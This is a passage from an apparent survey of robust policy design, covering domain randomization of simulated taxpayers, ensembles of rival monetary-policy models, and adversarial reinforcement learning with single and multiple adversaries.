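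It also matters whether the programmer draws parameters for each household or for the whole population. Suppose each of 1,000 households is assigned an elasticity of 0.25 or 1 at random with equal probability. Every episode then has about 500 of each, so the designer faces nearly the same population every time. A designer that must pick one fixed tax loses nothing, because revenue from a half-and-half population equals the average revenue from the two pure ones, and the best rate is 0.68 either way. But a designer that could adjust its tax to the population would never learn to do so unless the programmer redraws the mix in each episode.

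### Teaching simulated people to respond

Unlike friction, people's behaviour depends on the policy, so the simulator has to work out how people with each new draw of preferences would act under each tax. A household with η = 0.6 is best off working 84% of the hours it would work without a tax if the rate is 50%, and 67% if the rate is 80%. If the simulator kept its hours at 84%, an 80% tax would appear to raise 67% of the household's untaxed earnings instead of 53.5%, and a 100% tax would appear to raise even more.

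Retraining every household for every tax would be very slow. The AI Economist avoids this by showing its agents the tax rates, and *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this approach. Each agent's network takes the current policy and the agent's own situation as inputs, and similar agents can share one network. According to the paper, most earlier work that added learning to simulated economies taught agents a fixed rule, which researchers had to retrain whenever conditions changed.

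Randomized preferences can enter in the same way. Training such a type-conditioned agent goes roughly like this:

1. The program draws a population and a tax policy.
2. Each household's network receives its own parameters (such as η, ν and λ), the tax and its current wealth and wage.
3. The program rewards the household according to the utility function it has just drawn.
4. The shared network learns from all the households at once, so it gradually learns how any type responds to any tax in the range.
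5. The designer trains against these responses while the households go on learning.

If the households trade with one another, the network also needs information about the rest of the population, because one type's best response depends on how many households of the other types there are.

The network can interpolate between the types and taxes it has trained on, but it has no basis for responding to a new kind of tax, such as a wealth tax, until it trains on one. If it has seen few households of some type, such as very patient ones, it will simulate them badly, and the designer will treat the network's errors as human behaviour.

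Evans and colleagues tested their method on a version of TaxAI in which a government sets income and asset taxes. The learned taxes gave higher welfare than no tax. Households worked fewer hours at higher wages, consumed more and saved less. They all had the same utility function, so the test shows that agents can adapt to a changing tax, but not that they can act on different preferences.

### Random slips and mistaken interests

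A household can depart from its best response because it chooses carelessly or because it is wrong about what is good for it. The precision λ describes only carelessness. Careless errors become rarer as the stakes rise. A household with λ = 1 picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if the difference in utility is 1, but less than 1% of the time if the difference is 5. Careless errors also partly cancel out in a large population.

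Suppose instead that a household confuses its average tax rate with its marginal rate. It earns $40,000 and pays no tax on the first $20,000 and 50% on the rest. Its tax bill is $10,000, an average of 25%. It would keep $10 of the $20 from an extra hour of work, but it believes it would keep $15, so it works more than it would if it understood the tax. Raising λ doesn't help, because the household would only respond more precisely to the wrong rate. If millions of households make this mistake, they all err in the same direction.

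Mistakes of this kind also affect how the designer should measure welfare. Imagine two populations that save equally little. People in the first prefer to spend their money now, while people in the second want to save but give in to temptation each month. Spending data can't distinguish the two, yet compulsory pension contributions would make the first population worse off and could make the second better off. To represent the second population, a simulator needs one utility function that drives choices and another that measures welfare. If a programmer randomizes a single discount factor and uses it for both purposes, the simulated agents differ in their tastes but none of them makes this kind of mistake.

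Policy designers have mostly left such mistakes out. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) assume that every actor is rational, but acknowledge that real actors show biases such as recency bias and inattention. They add that it is hard to collect enough data on individuals to model human-like behaviour.

It might seem that reinforcement learning already supplies some irrationality. Programmers often reward a learner for keeping its choices varied, by adding an entropy bonus to its utility:

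expected utility + τ·H, where H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

H is largest when all actions are equally likely, and τ sets the size of the bonus. For a single decision, the noisy-response formula with λ = 1/τ gives the probabilities that maximize this sum. In the earlier house-building example, an agent trained with τ = 1 builds 73% of the time, the same as a person with λ = 1.

The match is misleading. Programmers choose τ to make training work, not to fit observations of people, and they usually reduce it during training. Trott and colleagues, for instance, gave the bonus to their simulated government, so it set subsidies almost at random early on and the other agents learned to respond to many levels. In long tasks, some versions of the method also count future bonuses, which gives the agent a reason to seek out situations where many actions are about equally good. People don't usually seek out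 situations in order to choose more randomly.

The noise also depends on how the programmer lists the actions. If the simulator offers three identical ways to rest instead of one, the share of agents who build falls from 73% to 48%. The noisy-response formula has the same defect. The bonus can't produce the household that confuses its tax rates, because the errors it adds have no consistent direction.

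The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine that training with the bonus solves a certain class of robust problems, because varied behaviour holds up better when the environment changes. But only the learner that receives the bonus becomes robust. Giving it to simulated taxpayers protects them against changes in their environment but does not protect the government that taxes them.

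### A compromise or a policy with memory

The tax rate of 0.68 is a compromise between two populations, so a government that can change the rate every year can do better. At 0.68, total income is 0.75 if the elasticity is 0.25 but only 0.32 if it is 1, so the government can tell after one year which population it faces. It can then raise the rate to 0.80 if the elasticity is 0.25 or cut it to 0.50 if it is 1. Over ten years, keeping the rate at 0.68 loses 0.24 in revenue compared with the best rate if the elasticity is 0.25, and 0.32 if it is 1. Adjusting the rate after the first year loses a tenth as much.

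A designer can learn to do this without anyone programming the inference, if its network has memory. OpenAI's hand worked this way. Its network was too small to store a separate solution for each simulated world, and OpenAI's researchers believed that no single way of moving would work in all of them, so it had to learn to adapt. They tested this in simulation by wiping the network's memory partway through a run. The hand slowed down, then regained its speed over the next few moves. The same thing happened when they changed the physics. On the real cube, the hand was most likely to fail during the first few moves, while it was still adapting.

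For a government, those first moves are years in which real people live under a badly fitting tax. A policy with memory has other risks as well:

- **The real population may not be among those it trained on.** Suppose that people respond with an elasticity of 0.25 up to a tax of 70%, but hide half their income at any higher rate. At 0.68 they look exactly like the less elastic population. The designer raises the tax to 0.80 and collects 0.27, whereas the fixed tax would have gone on collecting 0.51.
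- **People may work out that the government is learning from them.** If a few large taxpayers know that this year's response determines next year's rate, they can gain by earning less for a year so that they appear more elastic. A fixed tax gives them no such reason.

*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) is a more direct attempt to build a designer that adapts to unfamiliar people. In it, a government wants a consumer to choose clean products over dirty ones. The consumer tries products and learns which is cheapest. The government can change prices through taxes and subsidies, but each change has a cost, and it knows neither the consumer's preferences nor how the consumer learns. It uses one network to predict the consumer's next choice and another to decide whether to intervene, both with memory. The researchers train the government on many simulated consumers so that its policy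 adapts quickly, then test it on consumers with learning rules not used in training.

The designer with both the predictive model and the quick-adjustment training performed better than designers with only one of them, both without practice on the new consumer and after one practice run. Its success depended on how much the consumer experimented and how pessimistic the consumer was about untried options. In a simpler version of the game, noisy observations greatly increased the amount of experience it needed. The tests involve one consumer at a time, and the practice run assumes that the government can reset the consumer and start again. The consumers also ignore their own influence on the government's choices, so the experiments don't cover taxpayers who deliberately mislead the government.

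### When randomization should transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked when a policy trained only on random simulators must do well in the real world. They measure its policy regret in the real world. The policy may use memory. If there are M simulators and the policy acts for H steps, its regret is at most of the order of

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

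where D limits how long it takes to get from any situation to any other. Because this grows with the square root of H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the policy goes on acting. They also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a loss that grows with √H. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H itself, as it does under the fixed tax, which loses the same amount every year.

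The theorem depends on conditions that are harder to meet in economic policy than in robotics. One of the simulators must match the real world, and D must be finite, which requires that any mistake be recoverable. A robot arm can quickly return to its starting position, but a tax that drives firms abroad may do damage that no later tax can undo.

The bound also needs a long horizon to be useful. With ten possible populations, and ignoring constant factors, it falls below the worst possible loss only after more than 11,000 steps, which is more than 11,000 years for a government that changes its taxes once a year. The tax example needed only one year because its two populations behave so differently. The theorem is best read as an argument for memory, but a government can't rely on its numbers.

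When parameters vary continuously, no simulator drawn will match the real world exactly, so Chen and colleagues require a reasonable chance of drawing one close to the real one, in which the policy performs about as well. The main term of their bound is divided by that chance, so making the parameter ranges ten times wider than necessary can make the guarantee ten times weaker. If the policy's performance does not vary smoothly around the real world, the loss can again grow in proportion to H.

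Later work has tried to draw more often from the plausible simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) observes that uniform draws ignore existing data on the real system, and studies a method that fits the distribution to those data before training. Tax authorities have decades of such data. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), this method has been proved statistically consistent, meaning roughly that the fitted distribution settles on the true system as the data grow. For tax policy, the method faces the problem Sargent described, which is that data gathered under present taxes may be useless for predicting behaviour under an untried tax.

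A few real trials can also help. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 20 to 50 real trials substantially improved a pendulum controller trained on random simulators. A government might be able to run a handful of regional pilots.

*SPiDR* (2025) shows that a policy can respect a safety limit on average over random simulators and still break it in the real system. Suppose a designer may leave at most 10% of households in poverty, averaged over ten simulated populations. A tax that leaves 5% of households poor in nine populations and 55% in the tenth meets that limit.

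### The pandemic-policy tests

In a 2021 study of pandemic policy, Trott and colleagues, the developers of the AI Economist, tested a policy designer against errors in its simulator. They simulated the United States during COVID-19. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strict their restrictions are on a ten-level scale. The federal government chooses a subsidy of up to $55 per person per day, which makes strict rules easier for a state to afford. Each government aims to reduce deaths and protect economic output, with weights that the researchers inferred from its actual policies.

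In the unaltered simulation, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better. The learned policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment.

The researchers then altered two features of the simulator without retraining the policies:

- They multiplied the effect of restrictions on the spread of the virus by between 0.85 and 1.15.
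- They multiplied the effect of restrictions on unemployment by between 0.5 and 1.5.

The learned policies kept their advantage over the real policies across most combinations, and lost it only when both effects were far from their original values. The advantage persisted partly because the learned policies respond to current infections and unemployment, so their restrictions changed in the altered simulations, while the real policies' restrictions stayed at their historical settings.

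This was a test of robustness, not domain randomization. Both multipliers were exactly 1 throughout training, and Trott and colleagues mention randomization only as something that could improve the policies. The tax example shows the difference. A designer trained only on an elasticity of 0.25 sets a tax of 0.80. Tested on elasticities from half to one and a half times that value, this tax never loses more than about 3% of the possible revenue, so it looks robust. But it loses 36% if the elasticity is really 1, which is outside the tested range. Testing did not change the tax, whereas randomizing over both 0.25 and 1 in training would have lowered it to 0.68.

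The range for the virus looks narrow given how well the simulator fits. In the early months of 2021, which the researchers had kept out of the calibration, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. An error of more than 15% in the effect of restrictions seems quite possible. Nor did the tests touch anyone's preferences or rationality. The states kept the same goals and pursued them in the same way, and citizens appear only through the two effects. Trott and colleagues point out that a second period of strict rules might work less well because people tire of obeying, which their simulation does not allow for. Multiplying the effect by a constant does not capture it either, since fatigue depends on how strict the earlier policy was. (In separate work from the same year, Zhao and colleagues tested tax designers on agents with altered risk aversion.)

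### Economic simulators in 2025 and 2026

Few economic simulators randomize their agents the way roboticists randomize simulated physics. No tax designer appears to have been trained on populations whose preferences and rationality change between episodes. *MERMAIDE* comes closest, but it simulates only one consumer. Newer simulators contain far more varied agents, but use that variety for other purposes.

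Some papers hold preferences fixed. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which adds a basic income to TaxAI, the government and the households both learn, but all households share one form of utility. *Economic World Model* (2026) trains a network to imitate households in survey data and calibrates parameters such as the discount factor to suit the question being studied. Randomization instead uses a range of values, because the best-fitting value found by calibration may be wrong.

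*JaxMARL-BC* (2026) gives each household a randomly drawn return on capital and adjusts the spread of these returns until the simulated economy resembles the data. It doesn't train a policy designer on the results. Its simulator can train up to 200,000 households on a graphics processor, so limited computing power is becoming a weaker reason not to do so.

Other papers vary how people decide. *EconGym* (2025) covers 25 economic problems and lets the user choose the types of household, firm, bank and government for each, and the algorithm that controls them. *S²-MAS* (2026) runs the same households through a spending problem under three decision rules, including a language model that chooses alone and one that first receives the rational recommendation. Changing η or λ cannot turn one of these rules into another, so a designer would have to train on each rule separately to prepare for all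 of them.

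## Designing against several rival models of behaviour

An ensemble is useful when the designer is unsure about the form of behaviour and not just the size of a parameter. Suppose a government announces that it will cut income tax next year. Forward-looking households postpone bonuses and asset sales until the cut arrives. Other households respond only to taxes they have already paid, so the announcement has no effect on them. Drawing a new value of η changes how much the forward-looking households postpone but never makes them ignore the announcement.

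Designing a policy with an ensemble usually takes four steps:

1. Find the best policy for each model on its own.
2. Try each of these policies in every other model, and record its policy regret in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model.
3. Look for catastrophic entries, where a policy that works very well in one model wrecks the economy in another.
4. Choose a compromise by a stated criterion, such as the best average or the best worst case, and check it in every column too.

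Trusting the wrong adviser in the tax example costs the government at most 36% of the possible revenue. Central banks can make much worse mistakes, and most of the detailed work on ensembles is about monetary policy.

### Gradual interest rates in four US models

This research mostly studies simple interest-rate rules of the form

r_t = ρ·r_(t−1) + α·π_t + β·y_t

where r is the short-term interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The rule measures interest and inflation from their normal levels, and t counts quarters. The coefficient ρ determines how gradual policy is. If inflation stays one point above target, a bank with ρ = 0 raises the rate by α and holds it there. A bank with ρ = 1 raises it by another α every quarter until inflation comes down.

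Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, looked for the best rules in four models of the US economy, some with more than 100 equations. The models represented wages, prices and spending differently, but the best value of ρ was between 0.84 and 1.1 in all of them. In the Federal Reserve staff's model, setting ρ to 1 instead of 0 could reduce the standard deviation of output, a measure of how widely it swings, by one percentage point.

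Rules with ρ = 1 also transferred well. Two that the researchers had tuned to the staff model came close to the best achievable results in the other three models. More complicated rules were less reliable. Rules with 12 coefficients, tuned to one model, did slightly better than simple rules in that model but were much less effective in another, because the extra coefficients had fitted peculiarities of the first. A neural-network policy designer has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit one model's peculiarities far more closely.

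### The assumption that all four models shared

All four models assume rational expectations, meaning that people know how the economy works and forecast it without systematic errors. Gradual policy depends on this assumption. Spending in these models responds to long-term interest rates, which reflect the short-term rates people expect. If people expect the bank to keep raising its rate until inflation falls, a small rise today has a large effect on long-term rates. Levin and colleagues tested this by changing one model so that spending depended on the current short-term rate instead of a 30-year bond rate. The best values of ρ fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.56–0.80.

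Sargent warned in 1999 that the rules might have transferred so well only because the models were alike. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore chose three US models with very different accounts of expectations. In the forward-looking one, inflation depends on the inflation that people expect next quarter, written E(π_(t+1)):

π_t = 0.99·E(π_(t+1)) + 0.096·y_t + shock

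In the backward-looking one, built by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, inflation depends only on the past:

π_t = 0.70·π_(t−1) − 0.10·π_(t−2) + 0.28·π_(t−3) + 0.12·π_(t−4) + 0.14·y_(t−1) + shock

The third is a hybrid. People in it have rational expectations, but habits and overlapping contracts make spending and inflation slow to change.

The bank's loss is the variance of inflation, plus the variance of the output gap, plus half the variance of changes in the interest rate. The table gives the percentage by which each rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss any policy can achieve in that model. For comparison, the actual US loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

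| Rule | ρ | Forward-looking | Hybrid | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for forward-looking | 1.5 | 4 | 48 | unstable |
| Best for hybrid | 0.9 | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Best for backward-looking | 0.1 | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| Best average, equal weights | 0.6 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Best worst case (minimax) | 0.9 | 27 | 10 | 89 |

With ρ = 1.5, the interest rate would grow without limit if inflation and output did not respond. Forward-looking people respond to that threat, so the bank never has to carry it out. Backward-looking people react late, and only to rates already set. The bank therefore keeps raising its rate after it has done enough, and the economy becomes unstable.

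The equal-weight rule avoids the catastrophe, and its loss is only modestly above the minimum in every model. Levin and Williams also tried it in five models that were not used to design it, and its loss was 5% to 52% above the minimum. This was a useful check, but all five models include some forward-looking behaviour, and four came from the earlier studies.

A good compromise exists here only because the bank cares about output. If it cares only about inflation and steady interest rates, even the equal-weight rule has losses 38% to 127% above the minimum. In the backward-looking model, the bank can lower inflation only by lowering output, so the best rule reacts strongly to the output gap. In the other two, policy also works through expectations and the best β is close to zero, so no single β suits all three models.

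### How one model can decide the policy

The minimax rule (the equivalent of maxmin for a designer that measures losses) does worse in the backward-looking model than the equal-weight rule, although it is meant to protect against bad outcomes. The lowest possible loss is 19.5 in the hybrid model and 11.3 in the backward-looking one. Moving from the equal-weight rule to the minimax rule lowers the hybrid loss from 22.5 to 21.5, but raises the backward-looking loss from 12.7 to 21.5. This is an improvement under minimax because the rule depends only on the higher of the two losses, which falls by 1.0. The increase of 8.8 in the backward-looking loss makes no difference until the two losses are equal.

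Policy regret corrects for this by subtracting the loss that no policy could have avoided. The largest regret is 3.0 under the equal-weight rule and 10.2 under the minimax rule, so by this criterion the equal-weight rule is much safer.

The table also shows that a small difference in coefficients can greatly change a rule's loss. The minimax rule and the best rule for the hybrid model have the same coefficients to one decimal place, but their losses in the backward-looking model are 89% and 581% above the minimum. Levin and Williams call a model fault tolerant if its loss rises slowly as the coefficients move away from their best values. The backward-looking model has little tolerance for error in ρ, and its loss rises steeply once ρ passes about 0.75. A designer should therefore also test policies close to the one it has chosen, since real governments rarely carry out a policy exactly.

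### The price of insurance in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) had to set interest rates in 1999 for an economy that had never had a single currency. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models developed at the bank:

- **Slow inflation** and **fast inflation** are two versions of a small forward-looking model by Günter Coenen and Wieland. They differ in how wage contracts work, which makes inflation persist in one and fade within about a year in the other.
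- **Optimizers** is a model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, in which forward-looking households and firms maximize their own objectives.
- **Backward-looking** is the model that the bank used in its forecasts. Expectations in it depend largely on the past.

Kuester and Wieland express each policy's regret as the rise in the standard deviation of inflation, in percentage points, that would do equal damage. In the results below, the bank gives weight to inflation and steady interest rates but not to output, which roughly matches the priority that European law gives to stable prices.

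| Rule | Slow inflation | Fast inflation | Optimizers | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for slow inflation | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Best for fast inflation | 1.13 | 0 | 0.03 | unstable |
| Best for optimizers | 2.06 | 0.04 | 0 | unstable |
| Best for backward-looking | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Best average, equal weights | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
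| Half average, half worst case | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

How serious a rule's drawbacks appear depends on the unit of measurement. The equal-weight rule raises the loss in the optimizers model by 53%, but that economy is easy to stabilize, so the increase is equivalent to only 0.16 points of extra inflation variability. Kuester and Wieland conclude that a bank concerned only with inflation can insure itself with a moderate loss of performance, whereas Levin and Williams had found no robust rule for such a bank in their US models.

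The full minimax rule is a poor trade-off here. Compared with the equal-weight rule, it reduces the worst-case loss by 7% but raises the average loss by 17%. If the bank also cares about output, the average loss rises by 6% to 9% for the same reduction in worst-case loss. Kuester and Wieland's summary, that each 1% reduction in worst-case loss raises the average loss by about 1%, fits those cases better than the case in the table.

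They also worked out which prior would justify the minimax rule. A Bayesian would choose that rule only if certain that the slow-inflation model was right. If output counts as much as inflation, the prior must still put 96% on that model and the rest on the backward-looking one. The slow-inflation model gets so much weight because its inflation is the hardest to stabilize, which is not evidence that the model is true.

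In a revised version of the paper, Kuester and Wieland (2008) estimated how likely each model was. They started with equal probabilities in 1999 and updated them each quarter with data on output, inflation and interest rates. By the end of 2005, the fast-inflation model had a probability of 70% and the other three had about 10% each. The minimax policy would thus have depended entirely on a model with about a 10% probability of being right, and more data would not have changed this unless someone removed the model from the set. The probabilities are rough, since the calculation keeps every model's parameters fixed and assumes that the ECB followed one rule throughout.

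Kuester and Wieland's own proposal gives half the weight to the average and half to the worst case. With four equally weighted models, each gets 12.5% from the average, and the worst one, here the slow-inflation model, gets another 50%, for a total of 62.5%. This rule is less sensitive to small errors than minimax and can use new data. Still, the table offers little reason to prefer it to simple averaging. It lowers regret in the slow-inflation model from 0.07 to 0.02 but doubles it in the backward-looking one, from 0.12 to 0.24.

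An ensemble can also reveal policies that are too weak. When the bank cares about output as much as inflation, the best rule for the backward-looking model has ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5. Leaving aside the response to output, a lasting one-point rise in inflation then raises the interest rate by 0.5/(1−0.4), or 0.83 points. Because the rate rises by less than inflation, the real interest rate falls, and inflation can rise simply because people expect it to. This rule allows multiple equilibria in both versions of Coenen and Wieland's model. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003) found that responding to forecasts of inflation one year ahead worked well in five models, but that rules with longer forecast horizons were also prone to multiple equilibria.

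### Weights and shared mistakes

Weighting models equally favours whichever view has more models, as with the duplicated elastic population in the tax example. Three of the four euro-area models are forward-looking, so that view of expectations gets 75% of the weight. A policymaker who considers the two views equally likely should give the backward-looking model half the weight and divide the rest among the other three.

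Another experiment by Kuester and Wieland suggests that the range of behaviour the models cover matters more than the number of models. They considered a policymaker who believes almost entirely in the backward-looking model but gives half the weight to the worst case. In effect, this policymaker uses only the backward-looking and slow-inflation models. The resulting rule has a largest regret of 0.18, almost as low as the 0.16 from averaging all four models. If the policymaker instead believes in the optimizers model, the largest regret is 0.69. The optimizers and slow-inflation models both tolerate gradual policy, so using them together gives little protection if gradual policy fails.

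A mistake that every model shares is harder to deal with, because comparing the models cannot expose it. In all four euro-area models, people immediately understand and believe a new interest-rate rule, and monetary policy cannot change average output. The US studies assume that the bank knows the output gap, although Levin and Williams cite evidence that estimates made at the time are often poor. If one of these assumptions is wrong, every entry in a column may be wrong, and a rule that looks safe in all the models can still fail.

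Researchers can look for such mistakes by changing an assumption that their models share. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found a simple rule for stabilizing wages that performed well when they varied the model's parameters. But the best policy was very sensitive to how they modelled wage contracts, so randomizing only the parameters would have made the policy look safer than it was.

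Another approach is to use models that policymakers have relied on, so that researchers cannot pick a convenient set. Tetlow (2010), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, tested supposedly robust rules on 46 successive versions of the Federal Reserve staff's main model. These versions show how much one institution's view of the economy changed, but they are also likely to share mistakes.

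### Learned populations as an ensemble

The same procedure could work for a designer trained by reinforcement learning, but it would need much more computation. With ten simulated populations, the programmer would train ten designers, test each one on all ten populations and then train a compromise designer. In each of the 100 tests, the simulated people would need either time to adapt to the policy or earlier training on similar policies.

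*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies a similar idea to cooperation between programs, training one program to work with unfamiliar partners. Its training partners differ in how much they care about others' rewards and how heavily they weigh losses. These partners first learn in separate groups of different sizes, which makes each group more likely to develop its own conventions. The program then trains with partners from all the groups, while a minimax game adjusts how often each combination appears. For a tax designer, separate training could produce populations with identical preferences but different equilibria, such as one in which most people declare their income and one in which most do not. Randomizing preferences within a single population might never produce both.

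Programmers also have to decide how to create each kind of behaviour. *PopGen* (2026) compares two methods, using the same set of intended behaviours for both. In one, a language model writes code that directly controls a partner's actions. In the other, it writes a reward function, and a neural network learns to maximise the reward. Programs trained with the coded partners scored higher with new partners in all four test environments, averaged over five runs. This is encouraging for economic ensembles, because a rule of thumb such as "save whatever is left at the end of the month" is easy to code, whereas a utility function that makes it optimal may be hard to find.

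Language models can also simulate the people a policy affects. In *LLM Economist*, a planner proposes tax schedules to simulated workers whose incomes and demographic traits follow US Census statistics. Some are entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution, and others are public servants content with moderate rates. The planner achieves about the same welfare as Saez's formula. The population is varied, but it is not an ensemble of rival models, because one language model simulates everyone. If that model is wrong about how people respond to taxes, its entrepreneurs and public servants may be wrong in the same way.

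*Steering the Herd* (2025) compares two models of behaviour. Its planner chooses how accurate each person's information about a new car will be, and people also learn from what earlier buyers did. The paper works out the best policy for people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, then studies how a language-model planner adapts to language-model buyers who depart from that ideal. This resembles the first two steps of the ensemble procedure, but the paper does not train a compromise policy for both kinds of buyer.

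Data from a second population can help show whether simulated people are too narrow. *PolicySim* (2026) trains a policy for intervening in a social network whose users are language models. The researchers fitted these users to one platform's data and tested them on data from Weibo, a Chinese platform, where they outperformed a standard language model without that training. Because the test was of the simulated users, it does not show whether a policy trained on one platform would work on the other.

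*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) looks more directly for behaviour that existing models miss, in this case models of people using AI assistants. Its method evolves programs that generate personalities, and scores them on how human they seem and how much of the variety in real conversations they cover. It repeatedly found kinds of behaviour that the standard simulators lacked. In 239 live conversations with people, assistants trained on the new simulated users completed 23.4% more tasks than the baseline and took 45.2% fewer unwanted actions. But the method needs a large record of real conversations, and no government has a comparable record of how people respond to an untried tax.

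## Training against agents that try to make the policy fail

A designer trained on random draws or lists of models is prepared only for the kinds of people that a programmer thought to describe. Adversarial training leaves part of the search for difficult cases to a second program, the adversary, which is rewarded when the designer's policy does badly. Roboticists developed the method, and most of the evidence about it still comes from simulated robots.

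### A robot and its opponent

An error in a simulator affects a robot much like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts like a push against the robot's foot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a controller, the protagonist, while an adversary pushed the robot. They expected that a controller able to withstand the pushes would also cope with unfamiliar floors and weights.

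The two programs play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Whenever the protagonist earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r. If θ stands for the protagonist's network and φ for the adversary's, the protagonist's problem is to

maximize over θ: the lowest value of E[Σ r] over all φ

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Pinto and colleagues trained the two in turn:

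1. Both networks start with random settings.
2. The adversary's network stays fixed while the protagonist practises against it and improves.
3. The protagonist's network stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower the protagonist's reward.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two settle down.

The programmer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. An adversary with unlimited force can always make the robot fail. When the force is limited, raising the limit works like lowering α in CVaR, because the protagonist practises on worse cases. In the tax example, if the adversary can raise the elasticity above 0.25 by at most s, the designer learns a tax of 1/(1.25+s), which is 0.67 when s is 0.25 and 0.50 when s is 0.75.

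Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each of several simulated tasks. In four of them (running, swimming, hopping and walking), the adversarially trained controllers earned higher rewards than ordinary ones and varied less from run to run, even when nothing disturbed them. A fifth task, balancing a pole, was too easy to show a difference. The adversarially trained controllers also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. The adversary's attacks made sense to a human observer. For example, when the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further in the same direction.

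This method approximately solves an older problem, the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the probability of each next situation, given the present one and the action taken. The robust version allows a set of possible values for these probabilities and applies the maxmin rule across them. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that exact methods work for small problems, but larger ones need approximations.

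### How a single adversary misleads the learner

In the tax example a single adversary is enough, because revenue is always lowest when the elasticity is highest. Other policies can fail in two opposite directions. Suppose that a central bank changes total spending by x percent before it learns of a shock d, which an adversary sets to +1 or −1. The bank's loss is (x+d)², the square of the total change in spending. Its best worst-case policy is x = 0, which gives a loss of 1 under either shock. Alternating training misses it:

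1. The adversary settles on a boom, d = +1.
2. The bank learns to cut spending by 1%, and its loss falls to zero.
3. The adversary switches to a slump, d = −1. Spending now falls by 2% in total and the loss jumps to 4.
4. The bank learns to raise spending by 1%, the adversary switches back to a boom, and the cycle starts again.

If the programmer stops training after step 2, the bank appears to have a perfect policy, but it has only learned the habits of one opponent. If training continues, the bank and its opponent can keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Vinitsky and colleagues trace the general problem to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that players who keep responding to each other's latest strategy can cycle even in a very small game.

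Their own example is a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable once the wind stops. Adding randomness to the adversary doesn't help much if the program draws fresh noise around a single action at every step, as is usual. Strong gusts from both sides then cancel out over time, so the robot never experiences a steady wind from one side. The central bank would likewise see booms and slumps alternate from quarter to quarter, but never a two-year recession.

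*Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adversarial training usually protects a learner against the adversaries it has met but often fails against new ones, and that the training can be unstable because neural networks forget what they have learned. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) says that a learner may be too optimistic if its adversary is weak, since the true worst case is hard to find, or too pessimistic if the programmer has allowed the wrong set of adversaries.

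A policy designer can score well in adversarial training either because it is robust or because its adversary is weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. For example, a tax designer may still raise plenty of revenue at the end of training because its adversary has not learned how to lower that revenue.

### Training against several adversaries

A population of adversaries can break the cycle. If two adversaries face the central bank equally often and both choose a boom, the bank cuts spending, and either adversary can then do more damage by switching to a slump. Once one has switched, the bank's best policy is x = 0, and neither adversary gains by switching. Three adversaries cannot split evenly. If they switch one at a time, the bank alternates between cutting and raising spending by a third of a percent, and its largest loss is 1.78 instead of 4.

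Vinitsky and colleagues built this into a method called RAP. The program creates n adversaries with different random starting networks and picks one at random for each episode:

maximize over θ: the lowest value over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n)·Σ E[total reward against adversary i]

Each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in, and its reward includes no bonus for differing from the others. But if the learner adapts too closely to one adversary, another can earn more reward by attacking in a different way.

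The researchers tested RAP on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversaries added their own commands to the robot's, with at most a quarter of its strength. In the final tests, some parts of the robot's body had high friction and others had low friction, which the adversaries had never controlled. For comparison, the researchers also trained controllers by domain randomization, using the same range of friction from which they built the tests. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

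| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

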